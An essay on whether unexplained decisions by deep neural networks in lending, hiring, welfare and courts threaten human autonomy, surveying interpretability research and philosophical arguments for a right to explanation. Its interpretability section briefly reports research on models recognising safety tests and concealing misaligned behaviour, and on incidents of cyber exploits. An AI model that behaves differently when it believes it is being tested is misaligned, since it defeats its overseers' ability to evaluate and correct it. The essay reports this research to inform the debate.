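# Unexplained decisions of deep neural networks and human autonomy

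## What it means that no one can explain a neural network's decision

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The input numbers may stand for the pixels of an X-ray, the entries on a loan form or the words of a job application. The output may stand for the chance that a tumour is malignant, a credit score or a ranking of candidates. Such networks now help banks, employers, public agencies and hospitals decide who gets credit, work, benefits and treatment. The large language models behind chatbots, which produce text one fragment at a time, are also neural networks. Often nobody, including the people who built the network, can say why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write of large language models that "nobody really knows how they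 work internally" on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's site for research on its models' inner workings.

Two roles recur in this debate. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant, patient or benefits claimant. The overseer is the person who uses or checks the system's output and can depart from it, such as a loan officer or doctor. Autonomy is the ability to shape one's life by one's own goals and reasons.

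The ethical problem arises when the person affected by a decision asks for the reason and nobody can give it. Someone refused a bank loan may want to know whether the refusal rests on a mistake, whether it was fair, and what would change the result next time. If neither the loan officer nor the engineers can say, the applicant has trouble contesting the decision or planning around it, and the loan officer has little basis for deciding whether to overrule the score. Some philosophers hold that this wrongs the applicant and weakens human control. Others reply that a system with a good enough record needs no explanation, and that people also explain their own decisions badly. Which view is right depends largely on what exactly nobody can explain, which some simple arithmetic can show.

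### How a network computes and learns

The basic unit is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. Take one neuron in a toy credit-scoring network with three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1: income 0.8, existing debt 0.5, and time at the current address 0.3. Let the weights be 2.0, −3.0 and 1.0, and the bias 0.4. The total is

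(2.0 × 0.8) + (−3.0 × 0.5) + (1.0 × 0.3) + 0.4 = 0.8

A common choice of function keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron outputs 0.8. If the debt were 0.7, the output would drop to 0.2. If the debt were 0.9, the total would be −0.4, so the output would be zero and would stay there with any more debt.

Suppose a second neuron, which gives debt no weight, outputs 0.5 for the same applicant. A final neuron combines the two outputs with weights of 1.5 and −1.0 and a bias of −0.2, which gives 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5. A last function converts that to a score between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.62. The bank lends above 0.6, so the applicant gets the loan. If the debt had been 0.7, the score would have been about 0.40 and the bank would have refused. In a network this small, anyone can work through the arithmetic by hand and see that the higher debt caused the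 refusal.

Real networks differ mainly in size. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes the usual layout as an input layer, an output layer and "hidden" layers in between, and calls a network "deep" only if it has more than one hidden layer. In the tenth layer, a neuron's weights apply to the outputs of neurons in earlier layers, which have no names like "income" or "debt". Qwen3-8B, a small language model that anyone can download, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in total, according to the demonstration site *Neuron Persona Library*.

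Nobody types in the weights. Engineers choose the layout, collect examples (past loans, say, with a record of who repaid) and define a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. Training starts from random weights and repeats one small correction, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write as

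θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the list of all weights and biases at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each entry in the list, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose the weight on debt is −3.0, raising it slightly would increase the loss at a rate of 0.5 per unit, and η is 0.1. The new weight is −3.0 − (0.1 × 0.5) = −3.05. The training program corrects every weight at once in this way and repeats the process, typically for many thousands of steps.

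No one decides that debt should count for −3.05. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training but not the mechanisms inside the finished network. Developers do not design the network's faults either. Müller points out that a network trained on biased police or hiring records will reproduce the bias, even though nobody wrote it into any line of the program.

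### Sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot explain its outputs. *How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016), a widely used analysis of classifiers such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state knows how its system works but will not disclose it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people could not read the program even if they had it. The third is the complexity of machine learning itself, where the scale and mathematics prevent even specialists from explaining the outputs.

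Because of this, opacity is a relation between a system and a particular person, as Müller stresses. The toy network above could be clear to the bank and opaque to its customer. Müller calls that case "shallow" opacity and treats it as a matter of power, since the institution could find the reasons but chooses not to. With "standard" opacity, the experts cannot see the reasons either. Müller adds a "deep" kind, which no expert could remove, and develops it from privacy. Analysts of a large body of data may be unable to know what a system could one day reveal about someone, so they cannot promise anonymity or ask for properly informed consent. That claim concerns everything a system might do, and leaves open whether somebody could reconstruct why it produced a particular output.

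The sources matter because they require different remedies. A court can order a bank to disclose what it is hiding, and an adviser can translate a technical document for a layperson. Neither helps if the bank's own engineers do not know how the system reached its decision. In practice the sources overlap, and an institution that says its system is too complex to explain may simply prefer not to explain it.

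Neural networks' decisions are hard to explain because the computation is complex, not because it is hidden. Whoever holds a network can print every weight and record every intermediate number, a degree of access that few objects of scientific study allow. The *Neuron Persona Library*, for example, pushed each of Qwen3-8B's neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Simon and colleagues write that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They use "opacity" to mean concealment; in the wider sense common in ethics, complexity is one of its causes. The full list of multiplications that produced an output is a complete and exact explanation of it, but for a language model with eight billion weights, that list has roughly eight billion entries for each fragment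 of text, far too many for any person to use.

People who say that no one can explain a network may therefore mean that any of three things is missing. The first is a theory of why training works, that is, why repeating the correction above yields networks that do well on cases outside their training data. The second is an account of the mechanism in one particular model, such as how a bank's network generally distinguishes good risks from bad. The third is the reason for one output, such as why this applicant was refused a loan. Sharkey and colleagues separate the last two questions, and either can be answered without the other. A bank might establish by trial and error that an applicant would have got the loan with less debt, while having no idea how its network works overall. It might also know the general mechanism well and still be unable to explain one refusal.

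Even a correct causal explanation may not satisfy the person a decision is about. Müller argues that someone who asks why a bank refused them a credit card wants a justification in terms of reasons as well as a cause. "Your debt lowered the score" states a cause, but examining the network cannot show whether that kind of debt is a good reason for refusal. Müller also notes that nobody demands complete transparency from human decision-makers. People ask for justification only up to a point, which depends on the stakes.

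### How far understanding has come by late 2026

Simon and colleagues write that understanding of how training works "remains primitive". Engineers found most of the methods in use by trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. But they see a theory taking shape. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as those without the bend at zero that the toy neuron had. Others study networks with infinitely wide layers, where the mathematics becomes tractable. Simple empirical laws predict how performance improves as models and datasets grow. Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, which suggests common principles behind them. The paper proposes the name "learning mechanics" for the theory and compares the project to physics.

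Learning mechanics, the theory that Simon and colleagues want for neural networks, would do little directly for a loan applicant. It would describe networks coarsely and on average, as statistical mechanics describes the temperature and pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A bank might use the finished theory to estimate how much data it needs or how often a network of a given size will err, but the theory would not explain why the network erred about one person. It would help the applicant indirectly, by giving firmer foundations to the people who study particular models.

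Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts inside a trained network do. Their most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer whole networks. If that had succeeded, an expert could in principle have traced an applicant's data through components with known functions to the final score. Two of the leading teams have since moved their effort elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post of December 2025, reports that the company's team had found progress towards near-complete reverse-engineering disappointing, both its own and other people's, and that the goal still felt "far out of reach". Some of the obstacles are technical. Concepts seemed to be tangled across neurons and layers. The favourite tool for untangling them was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity of the first as a long list of simpler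 "features", only a few of them active at a time, but it leaves an error that shows no sign of going away. Networks also compensate when a researcher switches off one part, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. Newer models often work through long chains of text and calls to outside tools, so the causes of one final answer may be spread over hundreds of separate runs of the network. Neel Nanda, a member of the team and one of the field's founders, was even more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin, and saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

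The DeepMind team argues for carrying on because partial understanding can be enough. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its makers' intentions. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to that recognition from the model's internal activity, the misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. They had found one factor that mattered across many cases without understanding the rest of the model.

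Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar turn. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team long pursued a full understanding of the mechanisms and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their problem-solving without writing it out, so reading their written reasoning may catch less. Another is a run of incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, after which somebody has to establish what happened inside the model. The team therefore still has reason to study single decisions, even without a full understanding of the mechanisms. Investigating an incident means finding out what drove one action in one setting, which is closer to what the applicant wants to know than a full understanding would be. But this work takes specialist labour,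 which a laboratory spends on serious misbehaviour by its own models and is unlikely to spend on a declined credit card application.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company asks readers to treat as preliminary, shows what this sort of inquiry can find. Researchers took 129 two-choice questions that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered correctly and added a sentence about the user's intentions to each. Accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to a single internal feature and confirmed the cause by adjusting that feature, which brought accuracy back up to 93%. However, the questions were very simple, and the researchers knew beforehand which sentence had made the difference, while someone examining a decision about an applicant would not know which part of the file to look at.

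Tracing one case to its cause without that head start is harder because even a short conversation can set off thousands to millions of feature activations, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). The researchers tried averaging a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation before extracting features. In one test, a model had claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features related to arithmetic and digits, while the strongest averaged feature related to wrong answers in number puzzles, which is far more useful to a reader. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description 77% of the time. But the averaged features identified the right turn from among ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary features. The averaged features were easier to read but had lost some of the case-specific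 detail that a decision subject needs.

Another approach skips the features and translates a network's internal numbers into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The method can also reveal traits of a user that a model has inferred from context, such as gender or occupation, and a rejected applicant might suspect this kind of inference. However, the training does not directly reward faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced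 the output. A model may also register an applicant's gender without using it in the decision, so the description is a hypothesis for an investigator to test.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most single neurons can be understood and that the field misread its evidence. Researchers had long thought single neurons were hopeless to interpret because many seemed to do unrelated jobs. One in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks with too few neurons use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Neurons in current language models can activate in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata estimates that in one such model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these directions have one main job, another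 7% have two related ones, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata argues that many neurons only seem to do unrelated jobs because their original job has expanded. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Cammarata calls this account a working hypothesis and says that the exact percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

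Two further studies broadly support this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though some neurons still had mixed meanings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to stand for related concepts.

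Even if every neuron in a network has a clear job, so many may contribute to a decision that no one could finish reading the full explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire by a little-known author, reports a test that silenced the weaker neurons in 23 open models and counted how many had to stay on for the predictions to remain almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each fragment of text. At ten words per neuron, a full account of one fragment from the largest model would run to nearly three million words.

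The figure probably overstates the difficulty of explaining any one decision. Preserving a model's predictions across ordinary text takes more neurons than determine a single decision, and inneratom-ai also credits earlier work by the research group Transluce, which found small circuits of neurons that matched a model's behaviour well. Still, a short reason always requires someone to choose a few neurons to mention and show that the rest did not matter. Cammarata's result, if it holds, makes that choice much easier to attempt, because the candidates would have readable labels.

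All of this also requires access to the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply to Goodfire, notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether these techniques carry over to their non-public models, though the author expects that at least some of the work will. A bank or hospital that rents such a model over the internet normally sees only its outputs, not its weights. Because the weights are secret, the loan officer at such a bank cannot even begin to address the model's complexity.

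## Arguments that unexplained decisions undermine autonomy

Several philosophers argue that people lose some control over their own lives when a network's decisions about them are unexplained, even if the network is accurate and fair. If they are right, better testing of the network could not fully replace explanations, as it might if explanations only helped applicants to discover mistakes and bias. These philosophers disagree about what that control consists of, and so about what anyone would have to explain.

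### Planning a life around unknown criteria

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, gives the most direct version of the argument. In outline it runs:

1. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person cannot grasp what causes its outcomes.
2. People who do not know what causes an outcome do not know how to influence or predict it.
3. People who do not know how to influence or predict life-changing decisions are less able to shape their lives by their own goals.
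4. That ability, autonomy, has moral weight.
5. So opaque systems that make life-changing decisions threaten something of moral weight, however accurate and fair they are.

Vaassen uses the philosopher James Woodward's idea of a cause. On this view, poor references explain a failed job application if better references would have improved the chance of success with the rest of the application unchanged. Someone can know this without knowing how the system works inside.

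The main example is an imaginary system called GOV-1, which uses a questionnaire to select among all applicants for government jobs. Careful analysis has shown beyond reasonable doubt that no team of people, rival algorithm or combination of the two would choose better candidates. Rejected applicants can ask for a second assessment without AI, the government takes responsibility for any mistakes, and the public trusts the system. The only flaw is that applicants do not know how GOV-1 weighs their answers. A student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an international exchange, or whether it was a mistake to give up a role in the student union for an extra maths credit. Even something that looks irrelevant might improve the student's chances. The student also cannot weigh this career against other goals, such as raising a family or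 learning the sitar, without knowing what the career would demand.

The student in this example has a complaint before applying, and may never receive a decision. An explanation sent with a rejection letter would come years too late, so Vaassen also asks for hypothetical explanations, which tell people what would count if they applied. The same complaint would hold against a human committee whose criteria were just as opaque. Vaassen adds that a loss of autonomy brings a loss of responsibility. People are responsible for reaching a goal only if their intention to reach it reliably affects whether they do, and a student's intention has little reliable effect when the student has to guess what GOV-1 rewards.

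Step 3 is the weakest. Everyone plans without knowing things that will decide their future, such as the state of the job market in ten years, and few would call that a loss of autonomy. On some accounts, people are autonomous as long as they formed their desires and beliefs in a way that they accept. By that standard, a student who reasonably but wrongly chooses political science over physics remains autonomous. Vaassen replies that even John Christman, who defends such an account, denies autonomy to someone misled by a manipulator's distorted information. But GOV-1 deceives nobody, so the reply does not quite apply. Vaassen also says that it would be surprising if no lack of information could undermine autonomy, which is plausible but does not settle which gaps in knowledge do so. GOV-1 differs from an unpredictable job market because an institution chose to use it and could try to find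 out what it rewards. To show that the student's loss is a wrong, the argument needs a further premise about what institutions owe people.

If they do owe something, it is fairly modest. The student needs to know which changes in the answers reliably change the result. Analysts can find this out without tracing the inner workings of GOV-1, by recording many inputs and outputs and inferring statistically what makes a difference. Some patterns would be too fragile to plan around, such as a 0.02% boost to a narrow group's chances for having no numerals in a Twitter handle. Others would be well worth knowing, for example that applicants without a degree succeed only if they score above 150 on an IQ test and are firmly unwilling to believe conspiracy theories.

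Vaassen acknowledges that disclosure has drawbacks. If students learned that GOV-1 favoured debate club members, they would join for that reason, and membership would be a weaker sign of their skills. If it favoured graduates of expensive private universities, publishing this would mostly help the rich.

Step 3 also implies that people gain control when they learn how to change an outcome. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that they can also lose control when they are given counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Child protection agencies already use systems such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Suppose officials used such a system to tell parents what they must do to keep their child. The advice might be to turn up for appointments on time, or it might be to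 stop drinking, start mental health treatment or move house. Parents would have little choice but to comply, without knowing why the change mattered or whether the system was reliable. The advice would help them reach their goal but also give the state more power over them.

Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual explanation widens what people can bring about. The danger is greatest when the explanation offers only one route, as those from some of the best-performing methods do. Vaassen, who sees part of this problem, argues that people need a range of realistic options because the smallest change by some technical measure may not be the easiest for a particular person. Someone might find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode. But even with a long list of options, the parents could not question what was on it unless they knew the reasons for the criteria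 as well as the criteria themselves.

### Standing up for oneself inside institutions

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that institutions owe people the reasons for decisions about them. Vredenburgh starts with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge or the rules of the process. He cannot obey rules he does not know, contest a verdict he does not understand, or influence the rules. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt to their rules. It includes having a say in the rules (representation), planning how to meet them (agency) and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected (accountability).

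Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such a limit needs a justification, because it burdens the decision-makers and perhaps others. The case for a right to explanation is therefore:

1. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy, and opaque institutions threaten it.
2. Explanations protect this interest better than the alternatives do.
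3. Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.
4. So people have a right to explanation.

The interest is weighty only in institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have the authority to set rules and impose sanctions, while knowledge of the rules is spread across many offices. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power, or if it distributes goods so important that people have no real option to stay out. Private lenders and employers can qualify, as can the state. This fills the gap in the GOV-1 example. The student has a complaint against the government that nobody has against the job market, because the government sets the criteria and holds all the jobs in question.

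Vredenburgh wants explanations of the rules. A normative explanation states the rules and the main reasons for them. People need it to comment on a proposed rule or to see that someone has applied a rule wrongly. A causal explanation states the rules and what generally helps people satisfy them, such as what tends to make borrowers repay their loans. Neither explanation includes how a computer reached a particular decision.

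One could object to premise 2 that evidence of wrongdoing would serve as well as an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, all of which involved a personality test. Every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm that his test result was "red", the lowest score, and Behm's father filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission without any further explanation. Vredenburgh replies that the father was a retired lawyer. Most people who learned of a red score would not know that they had grounds for complaint unless someone told them why the employer thought the test was relevant.

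That is true of most people, but Vredenburgh also proposes that institutions provide free experts and advocates, much as welfare claimants have had caseworkers. If everyone had an advocate, evidence alone might suffice more often, as it did for Behm. The advocates would still need to know the rules to tell people how to meet them. The challenge therefore weakens the argument from accountability more than the argument from agency.

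One problem for premise 3 is that detailed explanations are too hard for most people to use, while simple ones may leave out what matters. Tailoring an explanation to each person would solve this but cost decision-makers too much. Vredenburgh instead proposes giving people a high-level description of the rules, with the free experts to help them use it. For a neural network, engineers can build a simpler model that imitates the original and describe the simpler model's rules instead. Premise 3 then depends on how well the simpler model imitates the original, which only testing can establish.

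Vredenburgh accepts that some systems can be described only very abstractly and somewhat inaccurately, and argues that the response should depend on the stakes. If little is at stake, the right does not apply. If a system imposes serious harms or distributes things to which people are entitled, the right forbids an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to conform to its rules. If it distributes valuable benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough, provided that everyone is equally well placed to compete. On this test, the government could perhaps keep GOV-1 and disclose rather little, since all applicants would be equally uninformed, though the student in Vaassen's example would still be unable to plan.

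### Making sense of what happened

People also want explanations they can no longer act on. Suppose a bank refuses a family a mortgage, the house goes to another buyer, and the family later asks why they were refused. The answer won't get them the house, but it still matters to them whether the reason was their debts, a clerical error or where they live. An unexplained decision can damage both what some philosophers call practical agency, the ability to act on one's values and plans, and what they call cognitive agency, the ability to interpret one's own situation and decide what to think of it.

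This distinction supports the argument that an institution may subject people to a system only if they could reasonably accept its use. Whether they could accept it depends on how reliable the system is, how much is at stake, whether it evaluates people on things they are responsible for, and whether it unfairly burdens some groups. Nobody could reasonably accept a system that makes serious decisions about them and leaves them unable to correct its errors or even understand what happened. So institutions that use systems for serious decisions owe people information. They owe more when the system is meant to judge conduct, as a criminal record check is, because an error then also misrepresents what someone has done.

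The claim about understanding is weaker than the claim about correcting errors. It rests on an analogy with lying. A lie told out of kindness can wrong people even if it changes nothing they do, because it stops them from understanding their own situation, and silence can have the same effect. But a liar knows the truth and hides it, whereas a bank that uses an opaque network may know no more than the family does about why it refused them.

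A narrower argument avoids this difficulty. It starts from deliberative agency, the ability to form judgements and plans for one's own reasons, which nobody can exercise without some knowledge. People have a claim to knowledge they lack only if it concerns something central to their lives and some person or institution either has it or is responsible for its absence. A bank that chose a network nobody can explain is responsible for the absence, so its ignorance does not by itself excuse it. The bank can still give its own reasons for using the network and following the score. This would partly meet the claim, since, as Müller noted, people who ask about a refusal want a justification as well as a cause. However, these reasons may be the same for every applicant, in which case they would justify a policy without telling this family why their score was low.

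### Consent and trust

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2022) question the value of the consent that companies often say their customers gave by accepting the terms of service. They analyse informed consent as a transaction with four parts: the person who consents, the party who receives the consent, what that party will do to the person, and the explanation given of it. A company whose system learns from data cannot give a full explanation beforehand, because it does not yet know which data the system will use or what it will infer from them. If consent is valuable because it lets people govern themselves with an understanding of what they are agreeing to, much online consent has little value.

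Kim and Routledge propose that a request for consent, much like a promise, also invites trust. They argue that consent to unpredictable uses of data is incomplete without some assurance that this trust is safe, and that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards gives this assurance in a way that nothing else can. They conclude that the idea of informed consent includes a right to explanations after the event.

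The right covers two situations. People whom a system has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation of what happened and why. Kim and Routledge give the example of a married couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband's credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Compensation alone would not be enough, because nobody can tell what to correct without knowing what went wrong, and a genuine apology includes an explanation. People who have suffered no harm can ask for an updating explanation of how the company has used their data. Trust should change with the evidence, and they need evidence to decide whether to let the company continue using their data. Similarly, a patient who agreed to have tissue surgically removed should be able to veto its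 later use in research.

The second premise claims too much. An independent audit or a reliable compensation scheme could also show that a company means to honour people's trust. Kim and Routledge describe readiness to explain as a fitting sign of commitment, but perhaps not the only one. They also suggest that giving a trusted third party, such as the government, a right to explanation would reassure users further. If other assurances count, the argument shows only that explanations are one good way to complete consent, not that people have a right to them.

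The argument also depends on the need for consent. Kim and Routledge concede that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or can justifiably be bypassed. A tax office, for example, does not normally ask people for permission to assess them. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in these cases, where people cannot refuse to deal with the institution.

### The overseer who has to answer for the result

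A loan officer, doctor or judge who relies on an opaque system may have to defend a judgement that is not really theirs. Vaassen's point about responsibility extends from job applicants to these overseers, and Vaassen credits Baum and colleagues with a fuller argument about the people who use such systems. In a simple version of the argument, people can answer for a decision only if they can judge whether its grounds are good. An overseer who sees only an opaque score cannot judge this, so they cannot properly answer for a decision that merely follows the score. An institution that blames the overseer anyway is using them to avoid responsibility.

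The first premise is too strong. Doctors answer for decisions based on laboratory tests they could not perform or explain, and they defend those decisions by citing the tests' record of accuracy. A loan officer could defend a policy of following an accurate score in the same way. The record is less helpful when the officer has evidence against the score. Suppose a network gives a low score to an applicant with heavy debts, and the officer knows that the sale of a house will clear those debts next week. If the officer also knows that the network had no data about pending sales, the officer has good reason to overrule it. If the network did have that data, the officer cannot tell whether it gave the sale too little weight or something else in the file outweighed it, so both overruling the score and following it would be guesses.

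*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes two systems that put judges in versions of this position. ADELE, a pilot for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict the outcome of a case but cannot show how it reached a particular prediction. Its users receive only a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a large language model, sorts cases by their legal merits and writes reasons for each classification.

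A language model can produce a plausible written reason that played no part in its classification, so the written reasons may be less useful than they look. A judge can still check such a reason against the law and, if it is sound, adopt it and answer for it. But a litigant who suspects a mistake in the classification needs to know what actually produced it.

A duty to explain can also constrain an overseer. Vaassen draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that experts who must justify themselves to laypeople may limit themselves to reasons laypeople can follow. An experienced doctor might then set aside a well-founded judgement because it would be hard to defend in plain language. The overseer needs grounds that a trained colleague could assess, which a patient may need help to follow.

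### Collective self-government

When a public agency relies on a system that neither officials nor citizens can follow, citizens lose some of their control over the agency. The philosopher John Danaher has called this the threat of "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. Another philosopher, Seth Lazar, argues that automated systems already exercise power over people by shaping what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), Lazar concludes that those who design and deploy these systems have a duty of explanation, which requires them to give the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to determine that this power is legitimate.

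The underlying argument is that people can accept power as legitimate only if they can judge whether its holders use it rightly, which requires reasons they understand. Opaque systems supply no such reasons, so government by them lacks legitimacy even when their decisions are correct. Abiri supports this with research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them intelligibly. But Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, and a misleading explanation could produce that belief as well as a true one. The research is therefore good evidence about what makes people accept authority, but much weaker evidence about what would justify it.

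The premise that opaque systems supply no reasons is the easiest to dispute, because the reasons need not come from the network. Abiri thinks an agency that cannot explain every output can still publish stable principles on what its system is for and what it will not do, send plain-language letters about decisions with serious consequences, and let people ask for a second look. Pamuk goes further and argues that explanations of individual decisions distract citizens from what they most need to judge. On this view, citizens need the government to defend the goal it has set for the system, and to explain how well engineers trained the system to reach that goal and who in society gains or loses.

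Pamuk's leading example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. It uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and 1,400 visa revocations were reported in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students any evidence against them. Telling a student which phrases had counted against them would help them appeal, but it would also teach other foreign students what not to write. Pamuk worries that counterfactual explanations create this kind of power over people. A public defence of the policy's purpose and effects would give citizens claims they could dispute.

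In Pamuk's view, full technical disclosure would not achieve this, because few citizens or officials could understand it. They would depend on specialists to interpret it, and these specialists do not answer to voters and often come from the companies that built the systems. However, a good public defence of a system would do little for a student it had mistaken for someone else.

### General rules or the reason for one decision

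That student needs to know what happened in one case, while a citizen judging the policy can manage with its general rules. Kim and Routledge show the difference with a simple scoring model that adds up weighted inputs:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

The x's are one applicant's characteristics, measured relative to the average applicant. The β's are the model's weights, and y is the score. A general explanation lists the largest weights, while a specific explanation lists the largest products of weight and characteristic for that applicant.

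Suppose the weights are 0.9 for income, −1.2 for missed payments and 0.5 for length of credit history. The general explanation would list missed payments first. Now take an applicant with slightly above-average income (0.1), an average number of missed payments (0) and a very short credit history (−2.4). Multiplying each value by its weight gives 0.09, 0 and −1.2, so the low score comes from the short credit history, even though that factor has the smallest weight. Someone who read only the general explanation would look first at missed payments, which did not lower this applicant's score.

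In a deep network, no fixed weight connects missed payments to the score, because their effect depends on all the other inputs. Both kinds of explanation therefore require separate methods, which can give wrong answers, so it matters whether a purpose needs the harder, specific kind.

| Purpose of the explanation | What the person needs to know | Are general rules enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead, as with GOV-1 | Which changes reliably improve the result | Yes |
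| Having a say in an institution's rules | The rules and the reasons for them | Yes |
| Correcting a mistake about oneself | What the file contained and how it counted | Sometimes |
| Making sense of a past decision | That a system was involved, and which factors mattered most | Not entirely |
| Redress after a harm | What happened and why | No |
| Deciding whether to keep trusting a company with one's data | How the company has used the data | Partly |
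| Overseeing a system | What data it uses and where it fails | Yes, until the overseer has conflicting evidence |
| Judging a public system as a citizen | Its goal, its performance and its social effects | Yes |

People can sometimes find a mistake in their own case by knowing only a system's general rules. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It therefore credited seasonal workers with income in periods when they had earned little or nothing, and issued false debt notices. Once public campaigns had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without learning exactly how the system had produced their own notice. But a neural network's behaviour can rarely be described as briefly as that method. A description of the method also would not have revealed a false entry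 in somebody's file.

The value of a specific explanation also depends on why people should be able to contest decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish theories that justify contestation as a way to correct errors from theories that justify it as a form of respect for the person. If the aim is to correct errors, an institution can compare the cost of specific explanations with the number of mistakes they would uncover, and might do better to spend the money on testing. If the aim is respect, the institution owes people an explanation even when contesting the decision would not change it. A false explanation serves neither aim, because it hides the error and misleads people about how the institution has treated them.

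## Arguments that accuracy or justification is enough

An institution that wants to make fewer mistakes can spend its money on testing a system instead of explaining it. Some critics of explanation requirements go further and hold that a good record is all anyone needs from a system. Others hold that nobody can supply the explanations people want, or that people really want a justification. Most of these critics would replace the duty to explain with a duty to test, audit or morally defend the system.

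### The comparison with medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London cited such gaps in medical knowledge to defend opaque AI systems. Buijsman (2026) summarises the argument in *Accuracy is not all you need!*: medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and people explain their own decisions imperfectly, so nobody has grounds to ask more of a machine. Where causes are poorly understood, a rule favouring explainable systems over more accurate ones would leave some diseases undiagnosed and send some patients for needless tests.

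Such a rule could also reward explanations that are merely plausible. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that taking out more tissue would stop cancer from returning. Nobody had properly tested this theory until clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong, and by then many patients had lost tissue they could have kept.

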